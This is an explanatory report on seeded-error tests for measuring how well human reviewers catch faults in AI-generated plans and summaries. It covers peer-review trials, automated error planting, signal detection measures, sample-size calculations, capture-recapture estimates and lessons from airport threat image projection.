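A seeded-error test gives reviewers a mix of sound items and items with a planted error. The tester counts how many faulty items reviewers catch and how many sound ones they reject. The test needs enough items of both kinds to show whether one version of a screen makes people better at telling good work from bad. Atlassian's experiment on polish and the controlled test of Magentic-UI did not have enough of both.

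### From software bugs to medical papers

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist, suggested planting bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remain, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. A programmer debugs the program without knowing which bugs are planted, or how many. The share of planted bugs they find estimates the share of real bugs they have found. The idea came from wildlife research, where biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

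Medical researchers later used planted errors to test the reviewers themselves. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They received 221 reports. No reviewer commented on more than five of the eight, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

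In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors.

| Paper | Errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee's trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter's first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
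| Schroter's second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter's third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Schroter and colleagues trained some of their reviewers between papers, but this made little difference. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, similarly found that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

These low figures may understate what people noticed, because a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and little reason to list the other six. The trials also didn't include a sound version of any paper, so a reviewer who found five flaws may have been perceptive or may just have objected to many things. A test of a review screen can avoid both problems by planting one error per item and including sound items.

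### Choosing tasks and planting errors

The tester should start with real requests and the documents those people had at the time. A random sample of office requests will contain few with serious consequences, so it helps to sample routine and risky requests separately.

The next step is to decide which types of error to plant, such as missing, wrong or irrelevant steps, and how many of each. The overall catch rate depends heavily on this mix. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 scientific papers and had two AI models review them. One model, Pixtral-Large, caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims when it read the text without figures, 36% of the numbers that contradicted the paper's own results, and none of the reversed trends. Its overall catch rate would have been much higher if invalid statistical claims had made up a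 much larger share of the planted errors.

The tester should also define severity before anyone sees the results. One reasonable rule is that an error is major if it would make the finished work fail the request or cause harm that is hard to undo. The missing action items in the council plan would be major because the mayor asked for them, while an unnecessary step to count the speakers would be minor.

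Each planted error should be plausible and leave enough evidence for a reviewer to find it. Alharbi ensured this by changing a claim in one place and leaving the contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper. In the council plan, the evidence is the mayor's request, but in the credit-card plan, neither the request nor the plan contained the evidence. A tester may still want to include errors without such evidence if real users will face them, but should report them separately because a low catch rate would probably reflect missing information more than careless reading.

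Reviewers must not be able to identify faulty plans from side effects of the editing. If the tester deletes a step from every faulty plan, those plans will be shorter, and reviewers may learn to reject short plans. The tester can restore the length by splitting one of the remaining steps in two. An inserted error should also match the wording of the rest of the plan, because a handwritten error may stand out in AI-generated text.

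### Clean twins and an agreed answer

For every faulty plan, the tester keeps a clean twin, the same plan without the error. The twin of the council plan would include a step for listing the action items.

Suppose half the reviewers reject the faulty council plan, and 30% of another group reject its twin because they think the background section is too long. The missing step then accounts for only 20 percentage points of the rejection rate. Without the twin, the tester might report that half the reviewers caught the error. Twins also make it fairer to compare errors planted in different tasks, because each twin shows how often people reject that plan without the planted error.

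At least two experts who didn't write the errors should then check the answers. They can compare the twins to confirm that the change is an error and that the clean version has no serious errors. Another expert can read only the faulty version, with plenty of time and the same documents as the reviewers, to see whether the error can be found. If the experts disagree about an item, the tester should fix it or drop it. These checks might have caught the problem with the dates in He and colleagues' flight task.

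### Assigning plans and recording verdicts

The tester assigns plans to screens and reviewers at random. Each task should appear on every screen equally often, with the same proportion of faulty versions. Otherwise one screen may get easier tasks, as may have happened when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their three summaries. No reviewer should see both the correct and the faulty version of a plan, because comparing them would reveal the error.

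The tester also has to decide how much to tell people. In Godlee's trial, one group didn't know it was taking part in a study, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found.

For each plan, the tester records whether the reviewer approved or rejected it, where they thought the error was, how long they took and how confident they were. The tester uses the location to check whether the reviewer rejected a faulty plan for the right reason. Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review correctly identified both where it was and what was wrong. The form also needs a way to report that something is missing, since a reviewer can't click on a missing step.

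The review time shows how much longer people take when they catch more errors. Their confidence shows whether they have doubts about the errors they miss, and it also helps the tester compare screens whose reviewers reject at different rates.

### Generating errors automatically

Writing hundreds of plausible errors by hand is slow, so researchers have started using language models to do it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to plant errors in papers accepted at a machine learning conference. It then tested whether AI models, rather than people, could find them.

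A model listed a paper's main claims, then wrote one error to undermine each claim, changing several passages if necessary to keep the paper consistent. In early trials, the models sometimes wrote superficial or stylistic errors, so the researchers told them to introduce a serious conceptual flaw that a reader could detect from the text alone.

A fresh copy of the same model then filtered out errors that were invalid or too easy. It also tried to find each remaining error in the altered paper, and the researchers discarded any it found.

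| Stage | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Left after removing easy errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| In papers that converted to PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Kept, with one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

The check for invalid errors removed hardly any, which could mean that the errors were good or that the model failed to reject its own invalid ones. To find out, two annotators read each of 29 papers in both versions. They agreed that all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's were real, which supports the first explanation, though the sample is small.

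The filter for easy errors has a much bigger effect on the results. It removed about 93% of GPT-5's errors, so the catch rate on the rest doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors in general. A test that compares two screens can still use the filter, because both screens get the same difficult errors. But a company that wants to know how many errors its reviewers miss should keep the easy ones in the test.

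Xi and colleagues also automated the scoring. Each model could return up to ten passages that it thought contained an error, and the software compared them with the altered passages using

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other ÷ number of words in the longer passage).

An error counted as found if the similarity was above 0.5 or if a language model acting as judge gave a positive verdict. These automatic scores agreed closely with the human annotators. GPT-5, the best reviewer, found 39.1% of the errors when all ten of its passages counted, 19.2% when only its top three counted, and 9.0% when only its first counted. A test that scores location therefore needs to limit the number of guesses. Otherwise, a reviewer could catch every error located in the text by marking every step of a plan.

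A tester can also save work by showing the same error to several reviewers. Alharbi put each faulty paper through 12 versions of the test, with two models and three runs of each, so every error had 72 chances of being caught. That makes 10,440 chances, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence, because most of the 72 reviews will probably miss an obscure error. Alharbi therefore used a statistical method that treats results for the same error as related, which gives 145 independent groups. Without this adjustment, the results would have looked much more certain than they were.

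### Two screens compared

Suppose a company is choosing between two review screens. On each screen, reviewers judge 40 plans with one seeded error each and 160 sound plans. Every plan goes to a different person, so the judgments are independent. Rejecting a faulty plan counts as a catch, whatever the reviewer's reason.

| Measure | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans caught | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
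| Sound plans rejected | 8 of 160 (5%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.76 | 0 |

Reviewers using Screen B have a higher catch rate, but they also reject five times as many sound plans, and their accuracy is lower than the 80% they would get by approving everything. The company would miss both problems if it measured only the catch rate.

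Sensitivity and the criterion come from signal detection theory, which assumes that every plan leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects the plan if this suspicion passes a threshold. In this model, the levels of suspicion for sound plans form a bell curve. Those for faulty plans form another bell curve of the same width but with a higher average.

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If it is zero, faulty plans look no more suspicious than sound ones. The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the reviewer's threshold. A positive criterion means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a plan, and a negative one means they reject readily.

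To calculate the two measures, let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(50%) is 0, and 5% lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations to the left, so *z*(5%) is −1.645. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

c = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2.

For screen A, *z*(55%) is 0.126, so

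d′ = 0.126 − (−1.645) = 1.77,

c = −[0.126 + (−1.645)] ÷ 2 = 0.76.

For screen B, *z*(75%) is 0.674 and *z*(25%) is −0.674, so

d′ = 0.674 − (−0.674) = 1.35,

c = −[0.674 + (−0.674)] ÷ 2 = 0.

Under this model, B's reviewers catch more errors because they reject more plans, both sound and faulty. If A's reviewers rejected 25% of sound plans, as B's do, the model predicts they would catch about 86% of the faulty ones, compared with 75% for B. For comparison, people's judgments of the everyday plans from He and colleagues give a sensitivity of about zero and a criterion of about 1.1.

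People's criterion can change without any change in what they notice. In Godlee's trial, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were only half as high. (The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so the difference is uncertain.)

In Alharbi's test, telling the models to verify claims raised the share of errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models may have become better at finding errors, or they may have raised more objections of every kind, some of which happened to be right. Alharbi's results don't show which, because Alharbi used the clean versions of the papers to compare review scores, not to count false alarms.

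### When the measures disagree

The conclusion that A's reviewers are more sensitive depends on the model. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives both screens the same score, 50 percentage points.

Another simple model even favours screen B. It assumes that a reviewer either notices the error or doesn't, and that people who don't notice it reject the faulty plan as often as they would reject a sound one. If *g* is the share who notice, then

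*H* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *F*, so *g* = (*H* − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*).

This gives 53% for screen A and 67% for screen B. The model may suit missing steps well, since a reader who doesn't think of the action items has no reason to be even slightly suspicious of the council plan. The bell curves are a better fit for a vague plan that gradually makes a reader uneasy.

The recorded locations can help settle this. If the second model is right, about 27 of B's 40 reviewers with a faulty plan noticed the error, so nearly all of the 30 who rejected it should be able to name the right step. If only 15 can, B's lead in the catch rate comes mostly from people who rejected faulty plans for the wrong reasons.

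Confidence ratings allow a more direct comparison. The tester can count only B's most confident rejections, setting the cut-off to match A's false-alarm rate of 5%. The bell-curve model predicts that B's catch rate would then be about 38%. If it stays above A's 55%, B is the better screen at that false-alarm rate, and this conclusion doesn't depend on either model.

Even then, the company has to decide how many false alarms a caught error is worth. In the test, B caught eight more errors than A and raised 32 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. But 20% of the test plans were faulty. If only 2% are faulty in real use and reviewers behave the same way, B would catch four more errors than A per 1,000 plans and raise 196 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch. The company might accept that many false alarms when checking payments but not when checking meeting notes.

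### How many faulty plans a test needs

With only 40 faulty plans per screen, the catch rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69% for screen A and from 60% to 86% for screen B. The 20-point difference just misses statistical significance, so B may have no real advantage in catching errors.

A's lead in sensitivity is even less certain, at 0.42 with an approximate interval of −0.27 to 1.12. The difference in the criterion is much clearer, at 0.76 with an interval of 0.41 to 1.11. The test therefore gives good evidence that B's reviewers reject plans more readily, but not that reviewers on either screen are better at telling plans with errors from plans without them.

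Testers should work out how many plans they need before they start. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. With catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of faulty plans per screen is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 55% and 75%,

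*n* = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 85.

The company would need about 85 faulty plans for each screen, more than twice the 40 it used. With 40, it had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 55% versus 65%, would take about 370 faulty plans per screen.

These figures assume independent judgments. If several people read the same faulty plan, their results will be similar, because some errors are harder than others. When *m* people judge each plan and *r* is the correlation between their results, the number of judgments must rise by a factor of

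1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

With five people per plan and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The company would need about 153 judgments per screen instead of 85, but only 31 different faulty plans. This is often worthwhile, since finding another reviewer may be easier than writing and checking another plausible error. But a handful of errors is too few, however many people review them, because the results might apply only to those errors. A similar correction applies when one person judges many plans, since a careless reviewer will miss errors in most of them.

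In a very small test, reviewers may raise no false alarms, which makes *z*(*F*) infinite and so the sensitivity too. A common remedy is to add a half to each count and one to each total. In the controlled test of Magentic-UI, reviewers raised no false alarms with the new screen and two with the ordinary trace. With the remedy, sensitivity is 2.2 for the new screen and 1.4 for the trace. This apparently big improvement rests on two judgments.

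### Estimating how many real errors remain

Mills's original use for planted errors was to estimate how many real ones people had missed. A company could do the same with a batch of AI-written summaries. Suppose it plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 15 of them, along with 12 real ones that experts confirm. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, they have found 75% of both. The number of real errors is then

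12 ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 16,

which leaves four that nobody found. (Before anyone uses the summaries, the company also has to remove the planted errors, including the five that reviewers missed.)

This estimate is rough. With 15 catches out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 53% to 89%, which puts the number of real errors between 14 and 23. That range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding the 12 real errors. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* shows how much one catch can change the estimate. In its example, a program contains 100 bugs, 20 of them planted, and a programmer finds 25. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If four are planted, the estimate rises to 125, and if six are, it falls to 83.

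Two reviewers can produce a similar estimate without any planted errors, an approach that the same report credits to M. Hyman. They have to read the same material independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all the errors, then their 10 errors imply a total of

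12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

Together the two reviewers found 14 different errors, so one probably remains. The simple formula breaks down if they have no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. The report therefore also gives a version for small samples,

(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1) − 1 = 14.9,

which makes little difference here but always gives a finite answer.

Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects remain after people inspect a document or code. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) notes that few studies had compared such estimates with the actual number.

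Both methods assume that every error is equally easy to find. If some are much harder than others, two reviewers will tend to find the same easy ones and the estimate will be too low. In an extreme case, a summary has ten obvious errors and ten that nobody can spot. Both reviewers find the ten obvious ones, and the formula gives a total of ten, so the summary seems to have no errors left. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. An accountant who checks the figures and a lawyer who checks the wording may find few of the same errors, even when together they have found nearly all of them.

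One remedy is to estimate each type of error separately. Suppose the 20 planted errors were ten false claims and ten omissions, and reviewers caught all the false claims but only five of the omissions. Suppose also that the 12 real errors they found were six of each type. The estimate is then six false claims and 12 omissions, a total of 18 instead of 16. The remaining errors would all be omissions, so the company would know what to look for. But each estimate would be less precise because it would rest on only ten planted errors.

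Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time and isn't always worthwhile. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared it with other ways of estimating how many faults a program contains, such as watching how quickly new ones stop turning up. When testing had found only a small share of the faults, planting even a few made the estimate far more precise. Once testing had found about two-thirds, planting faults was no longer worthwhile, because the added precision didn't outweigh the effort of finding them. The calculation assumes every fault takes the same effort to find, and it applies to software that people test continuously, not to summaries they read once. If something similar holds for reviewers, planting errors will be most useful where they catch few errors.

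## Do seeded-error results hold for real errors?

Seeded-error tests are better for comparing reviewers or screens than for predicting how many real errors people will catch. The strongest evidence comes from airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Security staff who were better at spotting the fakes also tended to be better at spotting real weapons that testers tried to smuggle past them. But someone who catches 80% of planted errors may catch a much lower share of real ones, or a higher one.

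### Planted errors can be easier or harder than real ones

Software engineers have studied for decades whether seeded errors are a good substitute for real ones. To measure how good a program's automated tests are, they make small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, and count how many of these "mutants" the tests detect. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five programs. They found that tests that detect more mutants also detect more real faults, and that this isn't only because some tests run more of the code.

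The result supports using artificial faults to rank sets of tests. It doesn't show that tests catch the same share of artificial and real faults, and automated tests, unlike human reviewers, don't get tired or skim. Andrews (2005) also found that mutants, which are faults made by small automatic changes to code, resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Someone who writes a clever error for a plan may also make it harder to catch than a real one. Discarding the easy errors, as Xi and colleagues did for their test on scientific papers, may make a test too hard as well.

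The fake threats shown to airport screeners are probably easier to spot than real ones. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some fakes seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers conclude that screeners probably catch more fakes than real threats, but that scores on the fakes are still useful for comparing screeners.

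They later measured part of this effect in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), in which 83 other screeners searched the same images. Screeners detected threats that lined up badly with the objects around them about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. This calculation leaves out the effect of implausible hiding places, which could be larger.

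Differences in difficulty between planted and real errors can badly distort an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a company's batch of summaries contains 40 real errors and reviewers find 20. The company doesn't know the total, so it estimates it by dividing 20 by the catch rate for planted errors.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
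|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (easier than real ones) | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% (equally hard) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% (harder than real ones) | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With easy planted errors, the company would think five errors remained when there were 20. In general, if reviewers catch a share *s* of planted errors and *t* of real ones, the estimated number remaining is the true number multiplied by

[*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] ÷ [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)].

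For the first row, that is 1 ÷ 4, or a quarter of the true number.

The best remedy is to collect real errors and plant those. GPT-4o's claim that the council vote was unanimous would be a good one, because no tester wrote it. A company can also ask experts to check a sample of ordinary output slowly against all the sources, then count how many of the errors they find were missed by its reviewers. This estimates *t* directly, though it leaves out errors the experts also miss.

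Airports can make a similar check with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared nearly 1,200 covert tests with four years of threat image projection (TIP) results at a European airport. They found that TIP scores predicted the covert test results, but an earlier study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

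Comparing two screens is safer than estimating a total, but it can still mislead if one screen is better suited to the planted errors. A screen that highlights mismatched numbers would do well in a test full of wrong numbers, even if most real errors were omissions.

### Errors are rarer in use than in tests

Half the answers in the controlled test of Magentic-UI were wrong, as were three of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. If only one plan in 50 is wrong in real use, reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors.

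People searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. According to Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

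Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion) for the other half, calculated from that group's published averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Tools missed when people could correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
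| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

People missed three times as many tools when they were rare, but their sensitivity hardly changed. They became less ready to say that a tool was there. (This is approximate, since the lowest false-alarm rate comes from only about six false alarms.)

Fleck and Mitroff argue that many of the misses were slips. People had got used to pressing the "absent" key, pressed it too quickly, and realised a moment later that they had seen a tool. When they could correct themselves, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. But the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and a test of ten people is too small to rule out a real effect. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that later research found corrections don't solve the problem in harder searches.

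People don't always miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays contained the target. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, they missed a higher share of targets in the 20% searches. Without this feedback, their miss rate didn't reliably change, but they raised more false alarms in the 20% searches. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets.

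Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found that people missed more tools when tools were rare, but they told people in advance how rare the tools would be. Both results would make sense if people miss more when they are confident that there is little to find. Someone who reviews an agent's plans rarely learns which errors they missed, but may still become confident that there are few errors after approving hundreds of plans without hearing of a problem.

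How often each type of target appears matters too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If an agent's plans often contain small errors but almost never a step that deletes shared files, a reviewer could be good at catching the small errors and still miss the deletion.

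All of these experiments used pictures, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to text. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while a person reading a plan has more time to notice a slip. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to inattention, and people's minds wander when they read, too. Rarity may be one reason so few of Anthropic's paid testers blocked the dangerous command, but no group saw dangerous commands often for comparison, so we can't tell how much rarity mattered.

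Errors can be made as rare in the test as they are in use, but the test then needs many more plans. The company comparing two screens needed about 85 faulty plans per screen, which takes 425 plans per screen if one in five is faulty and 8,500 if one in 100 is. Fewer plans are needed if the company runs the main comparison with frequent errors, then gives a separate group rare ones to see how far the catch rate falls. The company should also compare the screens on sensitivity, which may carry over to real use better than the catch rate. Even that isn't certain, because Chen and Howe cite studies of airport screeners and of staff who check cervical samples in which sensitivity improved after a burst of frequent targets.

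### Knowing about the test changes how people look

People who know they are being judged, as Ghosh and colleagues' participants did, may read more carefully than they would at work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people found more targets in visual search when a camera was filming them. In Godlee's trial, though, knowing about the study made no clear difference.

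Mixing planted errors into ordinary work reduces this problem, because reviewers can't try harder only when they're being tested. It may also make them better at the job. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Most of the better-controlled evidence comes from laboratories.

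Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a letter among similar ones and added displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68% to 76%. False alarms stayed rare and didn't significantly increase.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, but the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only false claims might therefore help its reviewers catch more false claims but no more omissions. Its test results would improve whether or not reviewers caught more omissions, because the results count only planted errors.

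Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with simulated breast scans. They added enough fake tumours to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told participants they were doing so. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the ordinary tumours than under the standard procedure, in which two people read every scan. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people didn't get better at telling scans with tumours from scans without. The two procedures also differed in who checked each image, so the fakes may not explain the whole increase.

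Chen and Howe suggest that fakes help most when targets are easy to tell from everything else, as a T is from an L. Targets are less distinct in medical scans, where a faint blob can look like a tumour. Plans are probably more like the scans, because a reviewer who expects to find a fault can nearly always object to something, such as a long background section. Planting errors at the rate airports use, typically 1% to 4% of bags, should increase false alarms much less than raising the share to 44%. Many TIP systems can't confirm this because they record only hits and misses, not false alarms.

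### Real errors don't always have an agreed answer

People may disagree about which parts of an ordinary summary are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 people recruited online to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions. Two people checked each description against its source.

The annotators mostly marked different passages. Counting any overlap as a match, their F1 agreement was 0.34 for hotels with long source texts and 0.28 for those with short ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a match also required the same error type, the scores fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

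Some disagreements were about judgment, such as whether an attraction ten kilometres away is "close". But many annotators did poor work. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. When the company's experts examined 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. If a tester used those 60 marks as an answer key, a perfect reviewer would have a catch rate of only 47% (28 of 60).

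The study shows that hiring two cheap annotators is a poor way to count the real errors in a summary, even with a bonus for careful work. Schmidtová and colleagues paid almost £800 and concluded that crowdworkers aren't suited to judging long texts when the judgments may be subjective. The study doesn't show how much careful experts would disagree.

Tests with planted errors avoid disputes over what counts as an error only by using errors that everyone agrees on. A catch rate of 80% in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how people handle contested cases, where even the user may change their mind about what they want. To cover these cases, a tester can have several experts judge the same items independently and report how many called each one an error. Schmidtová and colleagues did something similar with an older set of hotel descriptions, each with 19 to 22 usable judgments. They kept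 the share of people who saw an error instead of reducing the judgments to a yes or no.

Asking what would happen if the error got through also helps, because people who disagree about whether "close" is misleading may still agree that it matters less than the wrong city. Of the 28 real errors among the 60 passages, the experts thought that 13 were unlikely to lead to complaints and only two could lead to claims for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation.

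### Planting errors in live work

A company could plant errors in its reviewers' everyday work, as airports do. The middle column of the table describes established airport practice, mostly at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The right-hand column is a proposal for AI review based on that practice.

| Part of the system | Airport practice | Proposal for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | The fake exists only in the image, and the screener checks the bag again without it | The software never sends the altered plan to the agent, whatever the reviewer decides |
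| Telling staff | Screeners know that the system monitors them | Reviewers know that some plans contain planted errors, but not which ones |
| Feedback | Screeners learn immediately whether the threat was a fake | Reviewers see the planted error as soon as they decide |
| Frequency | 2.9% of bags | About the same, adjusted if false alarms rise |
| Variety | About 1,000 threat images for each type of machine, with at least 10% replaced every year | A large collection of errors based on real ones, with regular replacements |

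Even with the altered plan blocked, somebody still has to review the real one. If the same reviewer sees it straight after the feedback, they may assume it is fine because the planted error is gone. The software could send it to a colleague instead, or put it back in the queue for later. Reviewers should also use the same "Reject" button for planted and real errors, so they don't have to guess which kind they have found. Some work, such as a reply to a patient with chest pain, is too urgent for this kind of test.

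It isn't clear that feedback on planted targets helps people find ordinary ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students who got this feedback found 75% of the ordinary targets, and those who didn't found 68%. But the gap was similar in the part of the experiment with no planted targets, so the first group may just have been better at the task. Planting targets helped with or without feedback. Becker and colleagues still recommend giving feedback because it makes people look at the targets they missed.

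The hardest part may be stopping reviewers from learning to recognise planted errors. At the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues collected their images, screeners judged 65% of fakes among loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of fakes inside bags. The researchers recommend putting more fakes in bags but keeping some in trays so that screeners continue to check them. For the same reason, a company should plant some errors in short, routine plans as well as long ones.

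A company could test whether reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones by showing them a mix and asking which are which. If they do better than chance, the planted errors have some recognisable feature. Another warning sign would be if reviewers catch more planted errors over time, but expert checks still find just as many real errors in the work they approve.

Even realistic planted errors are a poor measure of an individual reviewer's ability unless there are many of them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. This held only when screeners missed more than 10% of the fakes on average, because an easy test doesn't separate good screeners from bad ones. For decisions that affect someone's job, they cite advice to aim for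 a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a *k* of about 3.9, or roughly 390 fakes. The airport had plenty of data because each screener saw an average of about 1,650 fakes over four years. Someone who reviews 40 plans a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would take 83 working days to see 100 planted errors and more than a year to see 390. A company with 50 such reviewers would collect 100 results in two days, so live seeding is much more practical for monitoring a review screen than for grading individual reviewers.
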